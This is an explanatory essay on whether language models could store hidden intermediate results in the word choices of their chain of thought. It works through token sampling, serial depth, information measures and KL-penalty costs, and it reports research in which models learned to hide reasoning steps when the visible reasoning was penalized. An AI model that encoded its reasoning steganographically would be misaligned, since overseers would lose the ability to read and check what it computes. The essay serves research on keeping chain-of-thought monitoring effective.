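# Can a language model hide useful computation in the wording of its chain of thought?

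## How a model's written words feed back into its computation

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given some text, it computes how likely each possible next piece is. A program then picks one piece, adds it to the end, and runs the network again. These models solve harder problems when they write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers now train "reasoning models" to write long chains of thought.

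A chain of thought is also the easiest place for a person to check what a model is doing, since it is mostly ordinary prose. But the same step can be worded in different ways, such as "So the total is 12" or "that gives us 12". If a model's choice between two such phrasings depended on some intermediate result, the wording would store that result, and a person reading for meaning would miss it. A common reply is that context nearly determines most words, especially "the" and "is", which leaves no room to store anything. Both the worry and the reply depend on how these models produce text.

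### From text to the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. OpenAI's help page *Understanding and counting tokens* puts an English token at roughly four characters, or three-quarters of a word. A model may have different tokens for "red", "Red" and "red" with a space in front, because they are different strings. The chain of thought also consists of tokens. OpenAI bills customers for these "reasoning tokens" even though the answer does not display them, and there can be pages of them behind a one-line reply.

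Nearly all leading models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer first mixes in information from earlier positions in the text, an operation called attention, and then transforms the numbers at each position separately. The numbers it computes along the way are called activations, and one run through the whole stack is called a forward pass. After the last layer, the network assigns a score to every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities.

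*Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), gives an example with the vocabulary cut down to four words. The text so far is "So long and thanks for". The network gives "all" a score of 1.2, "the" 0.9, "your" 0.1 and "that" −0.5, and these scores become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

The program then has to choose a token. It could always take the likeliest one, but this makes the text dull and repetitive, so it usually samples, which means drawing a token at random according to the probabilities. Most systems also have a temperature setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. In the textbook's example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95. The network produces the probabilities but doesn't choose the token, so its internal results can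 affect the text only by shifting those probabilities.

Suppose the token drawn is "all". The program adds it to the text and runs the network on "So long and thanks for all". The most likely next token is now "the", with a probability of 0.77. The cycle repeats, with one forward pass per token, until the text is complete.

### Why writing out the steps helps

Some problems split into parts that do not depend on each other. For example, one can count the even numbers in a list of twenty by checking all twenty at once and adding up the results. In other problems, each step needs the result of the one before. If the task is to start with 4, add 3, double the result, subtract 5 and then triple it, nobody can do the tripling before the subtraction is finished, and adding more people would not speed it up. The serial depth of a computation is the length of its longest chain of such dependent steps.

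A forward pass is very good at the first kind of work and poor at the second. Each layer does an enormous number of calculations side by side, but the layers run one after another and there is a fixed number of them. A chain with more steps than the stack can hold will not fit, however wide the layers are. (Networks do find shortcuts for some chains, so the number of steps in a problem as a person would solve it is only a rough guide to the number the network needs.)

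A model can get around the limit on how much it computes in one pass by writing down an intermediate result, which the next pass can then use. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares the chain of thought to the notes a person makes while working on a hard maths problem. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, call it working memory and argue that a transformer has to use it when the chain of reasoning is long enough.

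### Two routes from one position to the next

The first route is the sampled token, which enters the network at the first layer and passes through every layer. Anything the previous pass computed in its top layer can therefore influence the next pass from the first layer onward, as long as it affected which token was sampled.

The other route is the cache, where the system stores certain activations from every layer during each forward pass so that it need not recompute them for every new token. In a later pass, attention at layer 2 reads only what the cache holds for layer 2 at earlier positions, so it cannot use what layer 3 produced there. Information in the cache can therefore reach later tokens and higher layers, but never lower layers.

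The two routes also differ in how much information they can carry. The cache holds thousands of numbers for each position, but it only passes information up through the layers. The token is the only route back to the bottom layer, and it is a single choice from a list.

Suppose a toy model has 3 layers, each of which can do one step of a chain like the sum above. Writing 4 tokens takes 4 forward passes, so the layers run 12 times in all. How many of those 12 runs can be steps in a single chain?

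If someone replaced every token with a dot, whatever probabilities the network computed, the passes would still run and fill the cache, but the cache would be the only route from one pass to the next. A chain might start in layer 1 of the first pass, continue in layer 2 of the second, and end in layer 3 of the fourth, or it might stay within one pass. Either way, each step takes it up one layer, so it reaches the top after 3 steps and can't continue. Forty dots would not lengthen the chain, but they would give the network more room to work in parallel. This is why filler tokens, which have no content of their own, are of some interest in their own right.

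With the real tokens back in place, the first pass does steps 1 to 3, and the result determines which token comes out. That token enters layer 1 of the second pass, which does steps 4 to 6, and so on until the fourth pass finishes step 12. The table shows the longest chain that can end at each layer of each pass, first with the cache alone and then with written tokens as well.

| | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 | Pass 4 |
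|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 3 | 3 / 3 | 3 / 6 | 3 / 9 | 3 / 12 |
| Layer 2 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 5 | 2 / 8 | 2 / 11 |
| Layer 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 4 | 1 / 7 | 1 / 10 |

Both cases use the same amount of computation, 12 layer-runs, but arrange it differently. In general, a model with L layers that writes n tokens can do L steps in series through the cache alone and up to n × L through its written tokens. With 100 layers and 10,000 tokens of reasoning, that is 100 steps through the cache alone and up to a million through the written tokens.

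This is an upper limit because the token has to carry the interim result. If the result after step 3 is 9, the token "9" carries all of it. But a result that takes a thousand numbers to describe will not fit into one token, so the model must spread it over many tokens or write only a summary.

A standard transformer cannot use its cache to privately build up a long line of thought a little at a time. The text so far determines everything in the cache, and the network can compute all of it from that text within L steps. If you delete the cache and run the network again over the same text, you get the same activations, apart from rounding.

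At every token, a model can do some computation that leaves no trace in its words, up to the depth of one forward pass. For a large model, this may be a good deal of computation. But a hidden chain with more sequential steps than the model has layers must repeatedly pass results from the top layer back to the bottom, and it can only do this through the model's choice of tokens.

More formal treatments reach the same result. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) counts elementary operations instead of layers. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) concludes that for a model reasoning in ordinary text, the hidden depth of an entire run equals that of one forward pass. Both papers treat a hidden chain as ending wherever it reaches a written token, because people can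 ordinarily read what a token means. This convention is reasonable for comparing designs, but it does not settle whether a token might carry something besides its ordinary meaning. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge this. They can imagine that a model could use tokens in senses that nobody can decode, although they expect training on human text to work against it.

The count also assumes a standard transformer, and some current models may depart from that. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, describes reports that OpenAI's Astra sends activations through some of its layers more than once before producing a token. Kahn also describes the reply from OpenAI researchers that they had limited this to keep the reasoning legible. A fixed number of loops raises the limit on hidden steps but does not remove it. Feeding activations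 back into the first layer in place of a token does remove it. Meta's experimental COCONUT works this way, and Sheffield and colleagues point out that its hidden depth grows with every such step. Such a model can extend its hidden computation without encoding anything in its wording.

### Measuring a choice in bits

If long hidden working has to go through the choice of tokens, it matters how much a choice can carry. Information theory measures this in bits, where one bit is the information in the toss of a fair coin. The information in one chosen token is its surprisal, minus the base-2 logarithm of its probability:

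surprisal = −log₂ p

A token with probability 0.5 carries 1 bit, and one with probability 0.25 carries 2 bits. A token with probability 0.99 is so predictable that it carries only 0.0145 bits, which makes it a low-information token. Surprisals add up along a text if each probability takes into account all the tokens before it, so ten tokens with probability 0.5 carry 10 bits. Developers also use surprisal in training, usually with a different logarithm base. Jurafsky and Martin describe how training adjusts a network to minimize the average surprisal of real text.

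Surprisal describes the token that came out. To describe the position before the draw, one takes the average over all the tokens that might come out, weighting each by its probability. This average is the entropy:

entropy = −Σ p log₂ p

For the four-word example, the sum goes as follows.

| Token | Probability | Surprisal (bits) | Probability × surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0.44 | 1.18 | 0.52 |
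| the | 0.33 | 1.60 | 0.53 |
| your | 0.15 | 2.74 | 0.41 |
| that | 0.08 | 3.64 | 0.29 |
| Entropy | | | 1.75 |

Four equally likely words would give 2 bits, the maximum for four words, so this position is fairly open. If one word has probability 0.99 and a single alternative has 0.01, the entropy is about 0.08 bits. That is more than five times the surprisal of the likely word, because the unlikely word carries 6.64 bits on the rare occasions when it appears, which raises the average. It is easy to confuse entropy with surprisal when talking about "predictable words", and the size of the answer depends on which one is meant.

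Both figures depend on the context in which a word appears. In the textbook's example, "the" has probability 0.33 after "thanks for", or 1.60 bits, and probability 0.77 after "thanks for all", or 0.38 bits. A surprisal of 1 bit may reflect only the random draw, so the number of bits doesn't show what a choice is about. For the choice to carry an interim result, the network has to make the word probabilities depend on that result. The usual measure of how far it can shift them is the KL divergence between the altered probabilities and the ordinary ones.

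Putting such choices to secret use has long been called steganography, which means hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary. For example, the first letters of the lines in a harmless poem might spell out a name. Steganography aims to keep anyone from suspecting that there is a message, unlike encryption, which makes a message unreadable but leaves its existence obvious.

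## The argument that wording could carry hidden working

Two years before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, *Steganography in Chain of Thought Reasoning* (Ray, 2022) suggested that a model might store useful information in its phrasing. Ray notes that people can express one meaning in many ways. "I'm hungry", "My stomach is grumbling" and "I could use a snack" convey roughly the same thing, and a writer can also vary punctuation, word order, spelling and capital letters. Ray calls this freedom the "null space" of language. Developers usually train models to get right answers, so training can strengthen any pattern in the wording that happens to help.

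Ray's example is a system that works in several steps and sees a clue to the answer only in the first step. Its developers repeatedly sample many chains of thought, keep the ones that end in a right answer, and train the model on them. They also penalize the model for straying too far from the way it originally wrote. The phrasing varies at random at first, so "I could use a snack" might happen to appear slightly more often in successful chains where the clue pointed to answer B. Training on those chains strengthens the link, and the later steps can come to rely on it. Ray expected the penalty to push such links into choices of wording where the original model had no strong preference, though readers of the post disputed how much of the penalty this would avoid. Ray distinguishes this process from deception because it doesn't require the model to intend anything.

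Gwern, an essayist who writes about AI, gave a more detailed version in a comment on *By Default, GPTs Think In Plain Sight*, a November 2022 post by the researcher Fabien Roger. Gwern begins with GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model. It usually answered hard questions immediately, because answers tend to follow questions directly in its training text, and it often got them wrong unless the prompt led it to write out the steps. OpenAI then trained later models on human ratings, and Gwern thought the raters wanted answers that were both correct and short. A model could not keep its answer short if it showed its working. But it had computation to spare, because the whole network runs for every token and most tokens in a reply are easy to predict.

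Suppose the question is 42 × 42 and the model gives similar probabilities to two answers. By chance, an "a" earlier in the reply makes the lower number more likely, and an "an" makes the higher one more likely. The model writes "a", then the lower number, which is correct, so training makes it more likely to write "a" and to give the lower number after an "a". In Gwern's account this happens again and again, commas come to separate four possibilities instead of two, and eventually a polite opening sentence stores 25 bits. That would be enough to identify one of about 33 million numbers, while a four-digit number needs only about 13 bits.

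This account is incomplete, because on the next question the higher number may be the right one, and then training pushes the other way. Over many questions these pushes cancel out, unless the choice between "a" and "an" already depends a little on which candidate is correct. So a chance link between a small word and an answer can become a code only if training also links the word to the network's working.

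### Roger's case for open reasoning

Roger argues that a model which has only learned to predict human text will reason in the open. Roger compares a single forward pass to human intuition and a chain of thought to deliberate thinking. The model picks up the patterns in its training text, and people have written very little text with reasoning that a determined reader can't follow. To hide its working, the model would need a reason and a method. Roger thinks that finding these takes more serial steps than one forward pass can hold, so the model would first have to plan its code in readable text.

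This does not answer Ray or Gwern, whose codes need no planning because training builds them gradually. A commenter under Roger's post gave an argument that does apply to such codes. A network learning from human text predicts each word, but then reads the word the human author wrote, not its own prediction. A code in its word choices therefore could not improve its later predictions. The parts of the network that write the code and the parts that read it would also have to change together, with no reward for either until both worked.

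Reinforcement learning removes much of this protection. The model writes text, and the developers score it and adjust the network to make high-scoring text more likely. The model now reads its own words, so a useful pattern in them can raise the score. Roger expected such training to teach models steganography, partly because hidden storage could make the text shorter. He also expected later models to learn it if their training data included text from these models. Roger describes the post as speculation, and its reassuring half covers only the first stage of training. Today's leading models all go through reinforcement learning afterwards.

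### Kinds of hidden and unreadable reasoning

Ray, Gwern and Roger all use the word "steganography", but not always in the same sense. The phrase "encoded reasoning" is even more confusing. *How dangerous is encoded reasoning* uses it for a model hiding its true reasoning inside its chain of thought, and classifies this as one of three types of unfaithful reasoning. Other authors also use it for text in an obvious cipher. Narrower names help, because evidence that models can do one of these things may be weak evidence that they can do another.

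In steganographic reasoning, a model stores intermediate results in text that seems to be about something else, then uses them later in the same computation. For example, a model asked to multiply 42 by 42 might write a few sentences about being glad to help. The wording of one sentence stores 84 (2 × 42), and the wording of another stores 1,680 (40 × 42). The model recovers both numbers from the wording, adds them and answers 1,764.

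Steganographic messaging only passes on something the writer already has. In an example by the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons, two prisoners plan an escape but can exchange only letters that a warden reads. One of them has already chosen a date and hides it in the wording of a letter. Ray's system with the early clue is close to this case. Steganographic reasoning is harder because it requires storing a result, recovering it, computing something further from it and storing that too, possibly many times.

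Ciphered reasoning doesn't look like ordinary text. A model might move every letter 13 places along the alphabet and write "gur gbgny vf gjryir" for "the total is twelve". A reader can't understand this at a glance but can see immediately that it is encoded.

A chain of thought can also be readable and still misstate what led to the answer. *Side effects of length penalty in RL* describes a test for this with 5,000 multiple-choice questions. The model answers each question once without a hint and once with one, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a particular option. When an answer switches to the hinted option but the chain of thought does not use the hint as a reason, the test counts the chain of thought as unfaithful. An unfaithful chain of thought leaves out a cause of the answer, but its wording need not carry any hidden working.

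Some reasoning text is merely odd, such as the string "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" from OpenAI's reasoning model o3. Commenters on *The unintelligibility is ours*, a forum post about such text, disagree about the cause. One thinks o3's language drifted because nothing in training held it to a human style. Others blame a fault in the training that also made the reasoning less efficient, and note that most other developers' models write much closer to ordinary English. Another reports that the repeated words came mostly from later safety training, and that the earlier text had already drifted in meaning but did not loop in this way. Newer models are not always plainer. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote 0.55% of its reasoning tokens in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5, although the foreign words often made sense in context.

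Strange wording in a chain of thought is poor evidence of steganography, because steganographic text is supposed to look ordinary. Some strange wording, such as a string of repeated words, may do nothing at all. In the comments on *OpenAI detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models*, a 2025 forum post, one reader took a long, puzzling chain of thought containing the rare word "depurate" as a sign of full steganography. The reader later reread it with the coding problem in mind, found that it mostly made sense, and called the earlier claim overstated.

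### Five premises

The case for steganographic reasoning needs five things to be true.

1. The text has room. Meaning and context leave enough of the wording open to store useful results.
2. The model can write. It can make those open choices depend on a result that it has just computed.
3. The model can read. At a later position it can recover the result from the wording and compute with it.
4. Hiding beats openness. Storing a result in the wording leads to a higher score in training than stating the result.
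5. Training finds it. The code can grow from small beginnings, and training rewards it along the way.

The common objection about "the" and "is" applies to premise 1, but only for words of that kind, since Ray's three ways of saying he is hungry differ in nearly every word.

Roger disputes premise 2 for models that have only learned from human text, because the network would have to invent a code within one forward pass. The commenter's point that such models never read their own words is an objection to premise 5. Both objections weaken once reinforcement learning starts. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* gives a different reason to doubt premise 2, since a model that has trouble shaping its reasoning on purpose is unlikely to adopt a code on purpose. But Ray and Gwern expect training to produce the code without the model intending it,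 so this evidence bears less on their version of the argument.

Few people dispute premise 3 separately, since a model couldn't use a code that it can write but not read. Premise 4 has had the least attention, although the argument fails without it, no matter how much hidden information the text could hold.

### Why hide a result instead of stating it?

A commenter on Ray's post raised a basic objection: they could not see why training would favour disguising information that the model could state in plain language. If the model already has the answer, it can give it, and if it has only a useful fact, it can write that down and continue from there.

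The commenter allowed some exceptions, such as chains of a fixed length and systems that lose access to information between steps. For example, if a model takes notes on a passage before seeing the questions, and must then answer from the notes alone, it might benefit from packing extra details into their wording. This reason doesn't apply to an ordinary chain of thought, where the model can still see the question and all the earlier working.

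Ray agreed that straightforward reasoning would mostly be written openly, but replied that some thoughts are far from anything the original model would be likely to write, for instance when the reasoning calls for a new term or an invented thought experiment. If training penalizes unlikely text, hinting at such a thought through the choice among likely phrases may incur a smaller penalty than spelling it out. Gwern makes a related point with chess endgames. Computers have worked out the best move for every position with only a few pieces on the board, and nobody can briefly explain many of these moves in human terms.

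Such cases show that plain English can be awkward for expressing some results. The natural remedy is jargon or a new notation, but a reader would notice either one. Disguising the working has an advantage only if something also keeps the text looking normal. Ray's penalty might do that, and so might developers who penalize the content of the visible reasoning. *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (2025) reports that models can learn to hide steps when the visible reasoning is penalized in this way.

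Commenters on *OpenAI detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* argued that a model has reasons to keep using natural language rather than a private code. Most of its training text is in natural language, and it can learn from other models' chains of thought only if they share a medium. Translating between English and a private code would also use up some of the few steps that fit into one forward pass.

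The earlier toy model shows how much computation encoding and decoding can take up. With 3 layers and 4 tokens, it can do up to 12 steps in series. Suppose it needs one layer to decode the previous result from the wording and one to encode the next. The first pass has nothing to decode and the last has nothing to encode, so the four passes have 2, 1, 1 and 2 layers left for the real work. That makes 6 steps instead of 12, which is still more than the 3 available through the cache alone. Losing two layers per pass would hardly matter in a 100-layer network, but a complicated code could take many more. Reading and writing "84" in plain digits also uses layers, but the network has already learned to do that from human text.

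Gwern argued that models have a motive to hide their working because raters reward short replies, which leave no room to show it. Someone replied that training on human ratings seemed to make answers longer. For example, when asked for the largest number of points at which a circle and a triangle can intersect, GPT-4 gave the right answer, 6, and then explained it step by step anyway. The reply added that a company that wanted short answers could have one model reason at length and another summarize. An opening sentence with enough variety in its wording to store a calculation would also have to be long, so raters who dislike length would mark it down too.

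Gwern disagreed, arguing that the fair comparison was with an untuned model whose prompt made it equally accurate, and that such models ramble far more. Gwern added that busy raters would still prefer the shorter of two correct answers. Gwern also thought that stock phrases vary enough from reply to reply to carry many bits of information.

Later developments have mostly supported the other side. After OpenAI released o1, a commenter noted in the same thread that the company had done nearly what the reply proposed, with one model writing long reasoning and another summarizing it. Andresen (2026) observes in *How AI Is Learning to Think in Secret* that developers now train all the most capable models to write out their reasoning by default. These models therefore no longer face the trade-off between brevity and accuracy that Gwern described.

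Tokens still take time and money to generate, and a participant in the discussion of *The unintelligibility is ours* says that everyone uses some form of length penalty on the reasoning itself. This brings back a milder version of Gwern's pressure, whose most obvious effect is terser prose. One OpenAI model wrote "So we need implement analyze polynomial completely?", leaving out a "to", and elsewhere it dropped words such as "the" and "is". The commenter who pointed this out saw it as a possible first step towards steganography. Another replied that Llama 405B, a model from Meta, does the same before any such training, so the omissions may not come from a length penalty.

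Whatever its origin, the habit of dropping function words leaves fewer of them to carry a code. Each omitted "the" also saves a whole token, so a length penalty would favour such a code only if some other pressure kept the sentences fully grammatical. The code would then add storage without adding length.

How much a model could shorten its reasoning this way depends on how much of that reasoning states interim results. If a chain of thought runs to 10,000 tokens and its one interim result takes 3 tokens to state, stating it openly adds only 0.03% to the length, so training would put very little pressure on the model to develop a code. If a text instead has 1,000 tokens of necessary explanation and 1,000 tokens of interim results, a code that moved all the results into the wording of the explanation would halve the length. But that wording would then have to encode everything the other 1,000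 tokens had stated outright.

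## How many bits a predictable word can carry, and at what cost

The common objection, that context settles most words in advance, has a precise form. It is partly right, and simple arithmetic shows how far.

### The low-information argument

The argument has four steps.

1. Context often makes one word nearly certain. After "one of", for example, a writer might choose "the" 99 times in 100.
2. Seeing such a word tells a later reader almost nothing that the context had not already told.
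3. A word stores a result only if a later reader can learn something about the result from it.
4. A model could store more by choosing the unusual word more often, but then the text would stop looking normal.

A model therefore cannot keep its text normal and also store results in predictable words. This argument applies only to the words themselves, not to the activations the network computes at those positions.

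The closest published version comes from work on shortening chains of thought. In *Making Slow Thinking Faster*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) split a chain of thought into steps and prove that the information a step adds about the final answer, given all the other steps, cannot exceed the summed entropy of its tokens. They also tested the idea on 50 maths problems by replacing steps with a placeholder. Accuracy held up when they replaced the 80% of steps with the lowest entropy, but fell immediately when they started with the highest-entropy steps instead.

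*Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) repeated this kind of test on various models and tasks, and found that choosing steps by entropy was no better than choosing them at random. The bound still holds because it is a theorem, but the result weakens the claim that low-entropy steps are the ones a model can do without. The bound also applies to a step's total entropy, so a step of 200 tokens with 0.08 bits each could still hold 16 bits. Li and colleagues suggest dividing by the number of tokens so that long steps don't score high just for being long, but the resulting average no longer limits what the step can hold.

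The low-information argument requires a word to be predictable to a reader who doesn't know the model's interim result. Low entropy under the model's own distribution isn't enough, because the model may be using a code. Suppose a trained model always writes "so" when its interim result is odd and "therefore" when it is even. It gives one of the two words a probability of 1, so its own entropy at that position is zero. But a reader who hasn't worked out the result can't predict the word, and learns from it whether the result is odd or even.

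### The most a position can hold

Call the interim result M and the word W. The information that W carries about M is the drop in uncertainty about one of them on learning the other. It comes out the same in either direction, so one can calculate it from the word:

information = H(W) − H(W given M)

Here H(W) is the entropy of the word for a reader who does not know the result, and H(W given M) is the entropy that remains for a reader who does. The remaining entropy is never negative, so the word carries at most H(W) bits of information about the result. It carries exactly H(W) bits when the result completely determines the word. If each word appears as often as it would in normal text, averaged over the possible results, then H(W) equals the normal entropy of that position, which is therefore the most the position can carry.

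If a model is equally likely to write "so" or "therefore", the choice has an entropy of 1 bit. If odd and even results are equally common, the code above stores a full bit in that choice and leaves both words as frequent as before.

A choice between two words with probabilities of 99% and 1% has an entropy of 0.081 bits. To keep the word frequencies normal, the model has to use the rare word for something true of one result in 100, such as being a multiple of 100. Each position then carries the full 0.081 bits, so the model needs about 12 positions to encode one bit and about 165 to encode a four-digit number. If the two words were equally likely, 14 positions would be enough for the four-digit number.

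A code could pool many predictable words to store one number. Suppose that at each of 100 positions, the model would normally write "the" but would write "this" 1% of the time. If it writes "this" exactly once, the position of that word can encode a number from 1 to 100. To store an interim result of 37, the model writes "this" in the 37th position. The 100 positions together store 6.64 bits, compared with a maximum of 8.08, and "this" is no more common than usual.

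So the low-information argument holds for each word but not for a long text. In a chain of thought, 10,000 positions at 99 to 1 could together hold 808 bits, enough for about 60 four-digit numbers.

This encoding is slow. A later forward pass can't use the number 37 until the model has written enough of the run to show where "this" falls, which for a high number takes nearly 100 words. In plain digits, the same number takes a token or two. A long hidden chain has to carry results from one pass to a later one, so storing this little per word would slow the chain down a great deal, even if the total capacity looked ample.

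### What it costs to depart from normal wording

The entropy bound depends on keeping the statistics normal. A model could also treat a 99-to-1 choice as if it were even, writing the usual word for odd results and the rare word for even ones. That stores a full bit in a single position, and the price is odd-looking text. KL divergence puts a number on the oddness. If p(w) is the normal probability of each word and q(w) the altered one, then

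KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(w) log₂ [q(w) / p(w)]

The KL divergence takes the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of each word's new probability to its old one, then averages the results using the new probabilities. Suppose a model normally splits evenly between two words and now always writes the first. The ratio for that word is 1 to 0.5, so the divergence is 1 bit. If the model normally writes one word 99% of the time and another 1%, always writing the usual word gives a divergence of only 0.0145 bits, but always writing the rare one gives 6.64 bits.

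*Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) lists two standard facts about KL divergence. It is never negative, and the divergence of a whole text is the sum of the average divergences at each position, given everything written before. A code therefore can't avoid divergence by spreading itself thinly over many words, because the small divergences add up and can't cancel out.

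The cost of a stored message follows in a few lines. Write q(w | m) for the probability of word w when the result is m, and a(w) for its probability averaged over all the results. For any word and result,

log₂ [q(w | m) / p(w)] = log₂ [q(w | m) / a(w)] + log₂ [a(w) / p(w)]

because the two a(w) terms cancel. Now average both sides over the results and the words the model writes. The left side becomes the average KL divergence from normal wording. The first term on the right compares the word's probability for someone who knows the result with its probability for someone who doesn't, and its average is exactly the information the word carries. The last term no longer depends on the result, so its average is the KL divergence of the averaged wording from the normal wording. Therefore

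average cost = information stored + KL(a ‖ p)

This identity is called the golden formula in *Functional inequalities from the fundamental limits of Bayesian estimation* (2026), and *Comparing Comparators in Generalization Bounds* (2023) credits it to a textbook by Csiszár and Körner. The last term is never negative, so each stored bit requires at least one bit of divergence. In *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers*, Mguni, Ma and Wang (2026) apply the same identity to a person conveying a task through the wording of a prompt, and conclude that a KL penalty acts as an information budget. If the average divergence is at most 5 bits, the wording can't convey more than 5 bits, and rewriting it afterwards can't add any.

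The identity assumes that p does not vary with the result. *Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL* (Galashov, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2019) deliberately arranged this for simulated robots and mazes by penalizing an agent for departing from a default behaviour that had no access to the agent's goal. The penalty therefore limited how much the agent's movements could depend on the goal. An ordinary language model sees the question and may work out the interim result, but its choice between "so" and "therefore" does not normally depend on whether that result is odd. Where a normal model's wording already varies with the result, copying that variation requires no departure from its normal wording.

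When the two words are equally likely, the odd-or-even code stores 1 bit and doesn't change how often each word appears on average, so it costs 1 bit. At 99 to 1 it also stores 1 bit, but the rare word now appears half the time instead of once in 100. That change adds 2.33 bits, for a total cost of 3.33 bits. The total is also the average of the two words' costs, 0.0145 bits for the common word and 6.64 bits for the rare one, because the model now writes each half the time.

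| Normal odds | Most it can hold with normal averages (bits) | Positions needed per bit | Cost of forcing 1 bit into one position (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 50 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 75 to 25 | 0.81 | 1.2 | 1.21 |
| 90 to 10 | 0.47 | 2.1 | 1.74 |
| 99 to 1 | 0.081 | 12.4 | 3.33 |
| 99.9 to 0.1 | 0.011 | 88 | 4.98 |

A model that can choose between two words at odds of 99 to 1 in each of 12 or 13 positions could in principle store one bit across them with an average total surprisal of 1 bit. If it has only one such position, the average surprisal rises to 3.33 bits. To store a bit in predictable words, a model must therefore either use a lot of text or make the text odd.

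Practical codes fall somewhat short of the ideal. The run of 100 positions with a single "this" uses 8.08 bits to store 6.64. The other 1.44 bits come from requiring exactly one "this", which normal text would contain in only 37% of such runs.

### The effect of the random draw

So far the result has completely determined the word. With random sampling, a network might instead make "so" 90% likely when the result is odd and 10% likely when it is even. A reader who takes "so" to mean "odd" is wrong one time in ten.

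The averages are still even, so H(W) is 1 bit. For someone who knows the result, the word has the entropy of a 90-to-10 choice, 0.47 bits. The position therefore stores 0.53 bits. Its cost is

0.9 × log₂(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1 / 0.5) = 0.76 − 0.23 = 0.53

The two figures match, as they must when the averages stay normal. Randomness wastes some of a position's capacity but doesn't raise the cost per stored bit. If the model repeats the same tilt at three even choices and a later pass takes the majority, the error rate drops from 10% to 2.8%, at a total cost of 1.59 bits.

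Slightly tilting a word choice stores little information. Moving an even choice to 60 to 40 stores 0.029 bits, and moving it to 55 to 45 stores 0.007, so halving the tilt leaves about a quarter of the information. At 55 to 45, it would take about 138 positions to store one bit. In Ray's account, a code might begin with a chance link between a phrase and an answer. A link that weak incurs almost no KL penalty, but it also carries so little information that training has little to reward at the start.

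### What a bit costs in training

During reinforcement learning, developers often penalize a model for diverging from a reference model, usually a copy of the model from before this stage of training. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual objective as the reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model, where developers choose β. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the effect as a penalty for raising the probability of responses to which the reference model gave low probability. Without this penalty, training can settle on strange responses that exploit faults in the scoring.

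In practice, the training program estimates the divergence from sampled tokens. For each token, it subtracts the reference model's log probability from the trained model's. With the 90-to-10 tilt, the more likely word adds 0.85 bits to the penalty and the other word subtracts 2.32, so the expected penalty is 0.53 bits.

Some of these penalties are tiny. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) compares β = 0 with β = 0.005 and finds that the latter moderately reduces a collapse in the training of one small model. These programs use natural logarithms, in which one bit is 0.69 units, so at β = 0.005 each bit adds about 0.0035 to the penalty. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and the penalty adds up over the whole text, storing one bit at an even choice raises the average net reward only if it increases the chance of a right answer by more than 0.35 percentage points.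 The threshold is 1.15 percentage points for a bit stored at a 99-to-1 choice, and 4.6 for a four-digit number stored in even choices.

*ARMOR* (2026) tried a larger coefficient, β = 0.1, at which the penalty for hiding a four-digit number would be 0.92 points, nearly as large as the reward for a right answer under the same assumptions. Training at this setting still became unstable after a brief improvement. At β = 1 the penalty would be 9.2 points, but *ARMOR* describes penalties of this size as excessive because they suppress every kind of departure, including useful learning.

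The choice of reference also matters. The *ARMOR* experiments compared the model with its own best version so far instead of the original. If that version already used a code, the model could keep using it without penalty.

### Can free phrasing escape the penalty?

Ray wrote in *Steganography in Chain of Thought Reasoning* that hidden links in free phrasing "are not penalized". A commenter replied that a KL penalty does apply to them. If the reference model is equally likely to write "My stomach is grumbling" and "I could use a snack", and the trained model always writes the former, the penalty rises even though the meaning is the same. Ray accepted that any change to the probabilities counts, and revised the claim to say that hiding information adds the least penalty where the model is already uncertain.

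The cost identity shows what each of them got right. Suppose the two phrases are equally likely under the reference model. Always writing "My stomach is grumbling" incurs a 1-bit penalty, all of it from the change in the averages, and stores nothing because the phrase is the same whatever the result. Using one phrase for odd results and the other for even ones also incurs a 1-bit penalty, but it stores one bit and leaves the averages unchanged. The commenter was right that neither habit escapes the penalty. The second is penalized because the phrase depends on the result, even if a count of the phrases over thousands of texts would look normal.

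Ray's side was right that when the choice of phrasing is free, the KL penalty is no larger than the information carried. It stays small even if the model always follows its code, because KL divergence is asymmetric. As *ARMOR* points out, the version used in training penalizes a model for writing text that is unlikely under the reference model, but not for leaving out text the reference model would have written. Never using one of two equally likely phrases adds a penalty of only one bit. In the reverse direction, which averages over what the reference model writes, the divergence would be infinite, because the trained model gives the dropped phrase a probability of zero.

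"Cheapest" needs qualifying, because storing a bit takes at least one bit of surprisal at any position. At a 99-to-1 position, the first 0.081 bits take only 0.081 bits of surprisal, but storing more than that takes more than one bit of surprisal per bit stored. An even choice can store over 12 times as much before this happens. If a penalty applies and text is limited, training should therefore favour the uncertain positions, which is in effect Ray's revised claim.

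The commenter agreed that uncertainty matters but drew a different conclusion from it. Language models learn grammar early and almost perfectly, and are much slower to learn which ideas should come next. They therefore predict grammar with the most certainty, so changing the ideas in the text, in plain view, adds useful information with a smaller KL penalty. This is a good argument against codes made of odd grammar or misplaced function words. It is a weaker argument against codes made of synonyms, because the KL penalty is the same for an even choice between two synonyms as for an even choice between two methods of solving a problem. However, the choice of method can help by itself, without any code.

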